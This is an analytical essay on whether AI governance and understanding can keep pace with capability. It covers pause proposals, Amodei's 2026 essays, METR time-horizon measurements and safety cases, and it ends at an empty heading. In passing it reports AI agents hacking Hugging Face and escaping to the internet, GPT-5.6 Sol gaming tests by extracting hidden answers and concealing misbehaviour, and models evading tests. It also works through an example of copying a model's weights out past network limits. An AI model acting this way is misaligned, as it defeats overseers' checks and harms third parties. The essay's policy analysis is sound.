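The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter said labs were racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

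Although that phrase is about understanding, most of the remedies were about governance. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. Developers would also help policymakers to "dramatically accelerate" new regulators, liability rules and the tracking of large computing facilities. The signatories wanted to slow AI development and speed up government at the same time. If the labs refused, governments were to impose a moratorium quickly, a demanding task for institutions that the signatories thought were behind.

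The Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance measures would take longer than six months, but it hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. But most of those biologists worked in universities on public grants, and none stood to lose customers by waiting.

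No leading company paused. The Guardian (2023) reported that more than 30,000 people had signed the letter by September, and that Tegmark said he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom". Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own new AI company, xAI, in July. The letter's failure shows that a pause is hard to get, but not whether one would have helped.

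### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The first work in the letter's footnotes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days its authors, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a statement against the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought fear and hype about imagined future minds overshadowed these proposals.

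In their view, the letter drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Companies were taking people's work as training data, underpaying the workers who labelled it, and gaining power over everyone else. The critics wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results, because these harms come from what people and companies do.

In reply, they challenge the claim that there is a gap. A company that uses a novelist's books without permission knows what it is doing, even if it can't explain its model's weights. If it then talks about how mysterious its model is, people may forget to ask about the books. Bonta later made a similar complaint when he sued OpenAI.

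The Future of Life Institute answered the general charge in its FAQs without naming these critics. It called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning" and said that working on them did not rule out working on future risks. It also pointed to its support for the EU AI Act.

The institute is right that people can worry about both, and audits or liability rules would help with both. But the critics were talking about attention, which is limited. The pause would not have affected systems already on the market, so it offered nothing to the people those systems were harming. The EU later postponed its rules on hiring and lending but not those for the most powerful models. These were the priorities the critics had feared, though the EU chose them partly for practical reasons.

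### Amodei's request for faster institutions

In June 2026, three years after the letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put more emphasis on governments. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act, and he worried that even the policies governments had begun to adopt were at least a year behind.

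He used Collingridge's dilemma to explain why he had not asked for strict rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the worst risks would take, so a law might have missed them. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. If a company sets its requirements too early, he wrote, it may spend 95% of its effort on ones that hardly matter and miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety tests and report incidents.

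By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his model, and proposed:

- compulsory tests by a qualified third party for models above a computing threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers;
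- a government power to block or reverse a model's release if the risk is unacceptable;
- strong security for model weights;
- prompt reports of serious incidents.

This went further than his position in April 2025, when he opposed compulsory interpretability tests. He wanted the blocking power to cover only those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism.

In the same essay, he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about medicine. Drug regulators typically take seven to eight years over a new treatment, and he expects AI to produce many more for them to review. He wants them to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments and to approve effective drugs faster. Technology moves faster than regulators in both cases, so speed alone doesn't explain why he wants more checks on AI and fewer on drugs. His reason is a judgement about risk, since he expects AI to make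 drugs more predictable but to bring unfamiliar dangers of its own.

The Trump administration was already holding back models without a new statute. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration spent two months that summer restricting advanced models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government acted quickly, but without the protections Amodei wanted.

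### An option to slow down

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The number later rose to 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

They worried that companies automating AI research might make capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if people decided they needed one. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

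*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes a count of the letter's signatures by company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These people chose to sign, so the count does not show what most employees think. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Mowshowitz thought the careful wording allowed people with such different views to sign the same text.

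Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, thought this made the statement too soft. By his account, experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

The employees had asked government to make a slowdown possible. One answer came from lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety, in a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They asked the companies to work together to arrange a slowdown, and wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely" the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

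### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally badly aligned group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

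His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

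This essay is mainly about understanding and control, while the June essay was mainly about law. Amodei still wanted legislation, but he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

He also wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because companies would not have known how to use the extra time. He compared studying the models of that period for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers far more to work on, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

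He has a point, but he overstates it. In a test, GPT-4 had already tricked a freelance worker into solving a captcha for it, though people had prompted it to. The 2023 signatories also wanted time for governments, and a regulator can recruit staff without waiting for a better model. Another problem is that, if Amodei is right about the bacteria, researchers would need a dangerous model before they could study the danger. Understanding would then always trail capability, and people could only try to keep the delay short.

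### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Leaders of other AI companies quickly supported him. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips AI developers use, has called the risks overblown.

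President Trump refused the next day. He told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he soon called the companies' warnings "a hoax". Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes him as saying that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies. This was at least partly true after that summer's interventions.

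Trump understood the request, disagreed with it and refused within a day. The pacing problem does not explain this refusal, because a faster legislative process would not have changed his answer. Some members of Congress were more sympathetic. Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs a Senate committee with influence over AI policy, discussed a law on catastrophic risks, and another Republican asked for a special session.

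China's foreign ministry also responded critically, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. The Global Times, a state newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while also negotiating with it over safety. Later that month, however, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

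In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included pacing, risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. By then Amodei was asking governments to act faster so that they could slow companies down, though he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Slow the leader or speed the follower?

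For a gap in speed, these two remedies can have the same effect. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every T months and a law takes L months to make. Over that time the length grows by a factor of:

2^(L/T)

If L is 24 months and T is 4 months, the factor is 64. It falls to 8 if the legislature works twice as fast, 2^(12/4), or if companies take twice as long over each doubling, 2^(24/8). A single six-month pause, after which development resumes at its old speed, reduces it to about 23. Because the first two remedies reduce the factor equally, the choice between them depends on which is feasible and what drawbacks each has.

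Slowing AI down helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and a delay can instead reduce the pressure to act. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, it did not adopt stricter ones in exchange. A pause in training may also be followed by a jump in capability, because chips and methods keep improving and the first model after the pause can use all of those improvements. Amodei's plan addresses the risk of wasted time better than the 2023 letter did, because safety researchers already have a long list of experiments to run and evaluators could report whether companies were running them.

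Trying to speed up understanding and governance assumes that institutions fail to do the right thing because they are slow. Faster understanding requires more research, which few people oppose, but nobody can schedule its results. Faster governance may mean bad or arbitrary decisions. Amodei himself accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, because they have "grave powers". The restrictions of summer 2026 show the danger, since a government that can stop a model within days can also do so to punish a company it dislikes. A faster process also achieves nothing if the people in charge do not want the rule.

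### Limiting use until safeguards exist

Another option is to stop people from using a dangerous capability until somebody has dealt with the danger, without slowing AI down or speeding government up. Aircraft designers, for example, can work as fast as they like, but nobody may carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pausing scheme for AI companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and tells the others, who also pause theirs. They resume once adequate safeguards are in place, rather than after a fixed number of months. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a lab should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

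This is the most attractive remedy in principle, because people lose little if a model turns out to be safe. But it needs tests that reliably detect danger, and a model that recognises a test may pass when it shouldn't. It also works only if the regulator checks before the harm occurs. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so the power to block releases, which Amodei had proposed a month earlier, would not have helped. His September plan puts evaluators inside companies while they train their models, which comes closer to addressing the problem.

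### Rivals who do not slow down

Any company that slows down risks losing customers to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would rather both go slowly than both race, but each does better for itself by racing, whatever the other does. Both will then race.

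Outside inspection alone does not solve a true prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knows its rival has slowed down still gains by racing, so there must also be a penalty for racing. But AI companies may not face a true prisoner's dilemma. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes one leading developer as expecting that it would slow or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If that is sincere, the company prefers going slowly as long as its rivals do, and it mainly needs proof that they are, which embedded evaluators could supply.

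Competition law is an obstacle even for companies that want to cooperate. Rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel, and Lawfare argues that this legal uncertainty already discourages them from working together on safety. A government could remove the uncertainty fairly easily by stating what kinds of safety agreement it will allow.

There is no international regulator to do this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument applies to the year or two Amodei wants only if the United States and its allies have a lead at least that long or China slows down too. He relies partly on export controls to preserve the lead, but they give China less reason to cooperate.

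The objection is strongest if the main danger is what a rival would do with powerful AI. It is weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control such a system, because the country that builds it first would be the first to suffer. Trump's slogan depends on the winner being able to use the AI it builds. The objection is also weaker against small slowdowns. Despite its August pause, OpenAI released one of the world's most capable models in September.

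### Do the companies want to write the rules?

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former adviser on AI, wrote that Amodei's call looked like "regulatory capture", in which an established company gets rules that hinder its newer rivals. He also thought companies feared being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told the companies that if they found their own models frightening, they could slow down without "anyone else's permission".

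Trump raised the opposite doubt, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. Industry leaders have supported regulation that posed less of a threat to them. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Smaller rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the market leader.

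Anthropic has similar incentives. It published its own legislative proposal with Amodei's June essay and promised substantial money to promote it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn. A warning that a product may be too powerful can also advertise it, and some readers took the September essay for marketing.

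One reply is that the rules would mostly apply to the largest developers. The June proposal applies only above a computing threshold, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asked for lighter duties for small companies in an earlier essay. This answers part of the charge, but a start-up that later grew past the threshold would still have to meet standards that its older rivals had helped to write.

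The better reply is that companies have made commitments that require some sacrifice. A commitment is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less likely to make it. Suppose someone thinks a company is 50% likely to be sincere, and that 80% of sincere companies would admit outside evaluators but only 20% of insincere ones would. If the company admits them, the estimate should rise to 80%. If insincere companies would admit them just as often, for the publicity, the estimate should stay at 50%.

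By that standard, the evidence varies in quality. A company gives up very little by signing a statement about future tools or promising to slow down if everyone else does. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't judge that without the figures. OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence because they delayed work it wanted to do, although it was also under pressure after an embarrassing failure. Altman said OpenAI would put off going public until the following year to concentrate on safety, but it may have had other reasons too.

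Individuals sometimes make clearer sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives tone this down in public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear is a sales technique. His resignation is good evidence of his own beliefs but weaker evidence of his former employers' beliefs.

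Sacks, Huang and Trump have interests too, since they have invested money or political reputation in rapid growth. Comparing motives can't settle the argument, because a company may want a good rule for selfish reasons. The details of the rule are more informative. Embedded evaluators constrain Anthropic little if it can choose them, decide what they publish and dismiss them at will. They are a real constraint if a public body appoints them and they can report a problem without the company's consent.

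## Can the gap be treated as one quantity?

Measuring the gap every year would make it easier to choose between slowing AI down and speeding governments up. A company could show that pacing had narrowed the gap, and a legislature could show the same for a new law. Two preprints from autumn 2026 take a step toward such a measurement, one with a formula and the other with a graph.

### A formula and a graph

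Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki wrote the gap as a subtraction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

At time t, C_AI(t) is what AI systems in a particular deployment can do that has serious consequences. C_control(t) is the combined capacity of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI. G(t) is the gap between them, and it rises if capability grows faster than control.

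The Sienickis point out that this last step is only arithmetic. It holds for any two quantities, so it is not evidence that capability is outpacing control. They also say that neither term has an agreed scale. Subtraction requires quantities of the same kind, so three kilograms cannot be subtracted from seven metres. Converting both terms to scores between 0 and 1 would not help, because the scores would still measure different things. Whoever chose the scales and weights would also determine how large the gap looked and how fast it seemed to grow.

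Even with a common scale, a wider gap is not necessarily unsafe. Suppose safeguards stop being adequate when the gap, G, reaches 10. They would still be adequate if G grew from 2 to 4, but they would remain inadequate after it shrank from 15 to 12. The Sienickis call this boundary G_crit and do not give it a value.

The formula also has two terms where the claim has three, because C_control combines understanding and governance. If a government hired 100 inspectors in the same year that models became harder to monitor, C_control might not change. A reader of the formula would miss both events and could not tell whether to fund research or more inspectors.

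Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, draw the gap as two diverging curves, with capability growing exponentially and institutional oversight growing in a straight line. The drawing is conceptual, and the choice of curves guarantees that capability ends up ahead, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any straight line. For example, if capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, while oversight starts at 1,000 and gains 1,000 a year, oversight is still ahead after four years, at 5,000 compared with 4,096. A year later, oversight is at 6,000 and capability is at 32,768.

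The history of the AI Act suggests that oversight often grows in steps rather than at a steady rate. Developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the Act until 2 August 2025, when several took effect. Oversight can also move backwards, as when the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

### How capable is a model?

Capability is the best measured of the three terms, and METR's time horizon is probably its best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. A curve of this type has the form:

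p(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^β)

Here d is the time the task takes a human expert, p(d) is the model's chance of completing it, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When d equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If β is 1, the chance is 80% when d is a quarter of h.

The horizon therefore depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's was about 16 hours at 50%, but only about 4 hours at 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a fair defence of the growth rate, but employers who need work to be right nearly every time still have no figure to use.

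The growth rate depends on the period measured. In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates in which the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6, 7 or 17 in a year. METR had also changed its tasks, increasing the number from 170 to 228. As a result, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

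For the newest models, even the level is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of the hardest tasks that METR had little evidence of the limit of its ability.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had tried with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. METR had three ways to score such attempts:

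- as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours;
- as missing data, which gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400;
- as successes, which gives more than 270 hours.

These estimates differed by a factor of more than 20, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that can improve itself, relying instead on other test scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

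### Good at some things

All these figures describe software and related work. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work, so a model might manage a day's work in one field and a minute's in another.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. But the update also included work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people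 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which a human researcher and an AI would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models. GPT-5 made no real progress in the contest, although it has a time horizon of more than three hours. Growth from a horizon of $0 also can't be expressed as a percentage.

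The differences may be larger still in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their staff gave to AI. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of the difference arises because METR's human testers are new to each task, while an engineer who knows a project might finish the same work up to ten times faster. That alone does not explain a factor of 33 or 41. Naam's comparison is good evidence that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in an ordinary job, but probably not of the exact factor. He adjusted OpenAI's figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the benchmark estimates rely on a rule of thumb that converts one index into another.

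In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further and argues that the measure tells people almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers. He objects to the artificial tasks and also to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used. These are reasonable objections to reading the horizon as a forecast about jobs, but they matter less for comparing models, because the models are measured against the same tasks and human times.

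### Measuring understanding and governance

Nobody has a standard measure of understanding or governance. Several measures already exist or would be easy to set up, but each leaves out something important.

| Possible measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| **Understanding** | |
| Share of a model's concepts that researchers have identified | The total is a guess, and the missing concepts may be the dangerous ones |
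| Share of deliberately planted flaws that auditors find | Flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find |
| Difference between the misbehaviour a developer predicts and what it later observes | Situations nobody thought to include in the forecast |
| Share of harmful actions that a monitor detects from written reasoning | Reasoning the model does not write down |
| **Governance** | |
| Number of AI laws in force | Whether anyone enforces them |
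| Months from an event to a law | The quality of the law, and disagreement over which event started the clock |
| Number of officials who can test a model | Whether companies have to let them in |
| Number of independent evaluations | Whether the evaluator can publish what it finds |

METR's test of Sol illustrates the last row. A count of independent evaluations would include it, but METR warned readers not to treat it as robust formal oversight. OpenAI gave METR confidential information, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on that information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

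Some measures can rise or fall without showing whether things have improved. METR found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some comfort from how openly it did so, since OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in known faults, like the one OpenAI reported for Astra, can therefore mean that models behave better or that people understand them less.

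### One year, three answers

A small calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Set both capability and governance to 100 at the start of a year, and suppose that a governance index, which is invented here, rises to 120. Capability could be measured in any of these ways:

- By time horizon, which doubles about every four months. That makes three doublings in a year, so the index rises to 800.
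- By the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, which would take it from GPT-5's 150 to 165, so the index rises to 110.
- By the share of US firms that use AI. According to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026, this rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it would pass 24% within a year, so the index rises to about 135.

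| Measure | Capability after a year | Governance after a year | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 800 | 120 | +680 |
| Epoch index | 110 | 120 | −10 |
| Firms using AI | 135 | 120 | +15 |

Because G started at zero, the gap widens enormously by the first measure and slightly by the last, but governance ends up ahead by Epoch's index. The rows all describe the same AI and the same law, so the results differ only because the measures do.

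The Epoch row is the most misleading, because percentage changes in that index mean very little. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen other numbers. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same year of progress would run from 50 to 65. The figure in the row would then rise to 130 instead of 110, and the gap would widen by 10 points instead of narrowing by 10.

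Temperature works the same way. A day that warms from 10°C to 20°C has not become twice as hot, because in Fahrenheit the same change is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36%. Differences on such a scale are still meaningful. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but absolute values are "meaningless by themselves".

When Epoch launched the index, it also found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 15 points matches three doublings, or an eightfold increase. The 800 and the 110 in the table therefore represent approximately the same progress.

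Time has a real zero, so one task can be eight times as long as another, but a model that can complete the longer task is not necessarily eight times as capable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point about benchmarks in general. A score of zero rarely means complete inability and a score of 100% rarely means complete mastery, so doubling a score does not mean doubling the underlying ability. The invented governance index has the same problem, since nobody can say what 20% more governance would mean for a country.

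### Use spreads more slowly than capability

The share of firms using AI measures use rather than capability, but some writers think use is what institutions have to keep up with. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while critics answer him with graphs of rapidly growing capability.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes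 can kill people. A hospital, for example, cannot hand over diagnosis to a new model as soon as the model passes a medical exam.

On this view, a time horizon that doubles every four months does not mean institutions must also double their speed. Most of AI's effects on society arrive only when people use it, which gives regulators, courts and employers time to learn from early mistakes. Institutions also help determine how quickly AI is adopted, because a hospital or an aviation regulator can refuse an unproven product.

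The argument fits many harms well. A biased hiring program harms more people as more employers use it, so the number of users is a better guide to how urgent the problem is than the model's math score. Even then, counting firms is crude, because a firm where one employee uses AI to tidy up emails counts the same as a firm that uses AI agents to run its payroll.

However, some harms don't require wide adoption. The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face had no customers. If one person used a model to make a biological weapon, the adoption figures would hardly change. And if AI speeds up AI research, the important users may be a few hundred people inside one company.

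Narayanan and Kapoor propose putting the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email provider can scan for fraud whoever wrote the message. This works well for email fraud, where providers already have filters and can improve them after each attack. It is less reassuring for harms that have no such filter.

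It seems best to measure the gap differently for different kinds of harm. If damage grows with the number of users, governance has to keep up with adoption, but if a handful of people or agents could cause the damage, governance has to deal with the capability as soon as anybody has it. A single gap cannot represent both situations, because institutions may have decades in the first and no time in the second.

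### Three runners who push one another

Capability, understanding and governance each affect how fast the others advance, though talk of a race suggests that they advance independently. For example, more capable AI systems can speed up safety research by working as automated alignment researchers.

AI's capability also affects how fast it improves. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research. Each new model then arrives sooner, which leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one.

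The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR concluded that extra computing power did not explain it, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning about the 80% from the public version. Governance affected understanding here, because no law required disclosure and the company could decide how much everyone else learned.

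Understanding can also increase capability. Developers used scaling laws to predict how much they would gain from larger training runs, which helped justify paying for them. Governance can slow capability, as OpenAI's pauses did. It can also add to understanding, as when a law requires companies to record incidents they would otherwise forget.

These connections make it hard to interpret even a perfectly measured gap. Suppose capability and understanding share a scale and start at 100 and 50. Capability doubles every year. AI also helps with safety research, so each year understanding grows by half of that year's starting capability:

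| Year | Capability | Understanding | Difference | Understanding as a share of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Someone who measures the gap by subtraction will report that it has grown eightfold in three years, while someone who uses division will report no change. A government that halved the growth of AI capability to protect the public would also slow the research that depends on capable AI. Whether this made people safer would depend on how much that research benefited from more capable AI and how much from giving human researchers extra time. G(t) does not include these effects because it measures only the levels of the two quantities at a given moment.

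### One danger and its safeguard

For a practical assessment, the Sienickis would keep a separate requirement for each way that things could go wrong. They do not recommend using their formula as a score, because an overall figure can hide a failure. Suppose safeguards against hacking and biological weapons each exceed what is needed by 6 points, while the safeguard against theft of a model falls short by 3. The average is a surplus of 3 points, even though a thief can still take the model.

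Amin and colleagues deal with this problem in their proposed index for deciding whether to release a model. The index includes a gate whose value is either 0 or 1. If a model breaches a critical safety condition, the gate blocks its release, however well the model scores on everything else.

AI companies already do something similar when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI helps the company make two years of research progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

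We can check this by asking whether the company has reached the threshold and whether the promised protections work, without subtracting security from research speed. There is cause for alarm if the company has reached the threshold and the protections don't work. This threshold also avoids the problem with Epoch's arbitrary zero, because it depends on how much steeper the line has become. A rise from 15 points a year to 30 is a doubling wherever the scale starts.

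The answers can still be disputed. In August Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. After METR's investigation, Ajeya Cotra, who works there, said it looked as if the company had already crossed it, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's best estimate of twice the speed is exactly at the threshold, and its range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above it. A threshold needs a rule for this kind of uncertainty. The cautious rule would be to have the protections ready once the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, since they take time to build and do little harm if early.

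A safety case is a more detailed version of the same idea. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer has to state what could go wrong, what prevents it and what the argument assumes.

Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent could not copy its own weights to an outside computer. The weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the network lets out at most 10 gigabytes a day, so copying them would take 100 days. Security staff check the outgoing traffic every week. The capability and the safeguard can now both be measured in days, and the margin between them is 93 days. If an agent learned to compress the weights to a tenth of their size, the margin would fall to 3 days, and the company would know which protection to improve.

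The calculation assumes that the agent cannot find another way out. OpenAI's hacking tests relied on a similar assumption, that each agent worked alone and offline. If the company had made this a written condition for continuing, the staff who saw an agent reach the internet in May would have had a clear reason to stop the tests.

Time can serve as a common unit for many safeguards. The Sienickis compare the interval between important changes to a system with the time people need to assess each change and respond to it. Both are measured in weeks or months, so the comparison needs no scale for capability or control. It also uses the kind of dates Ogburn needed for his lag. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by more than half in 11 weeks. But such a delay is harmless if the existing safeguards cover the change, or if the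 company waits for the result before using the new model.

All these comparisons cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, did not account for agents working together. Companies also write most of the thresholds themselves and judge whether they have reached them.

### What the single phrase still does well

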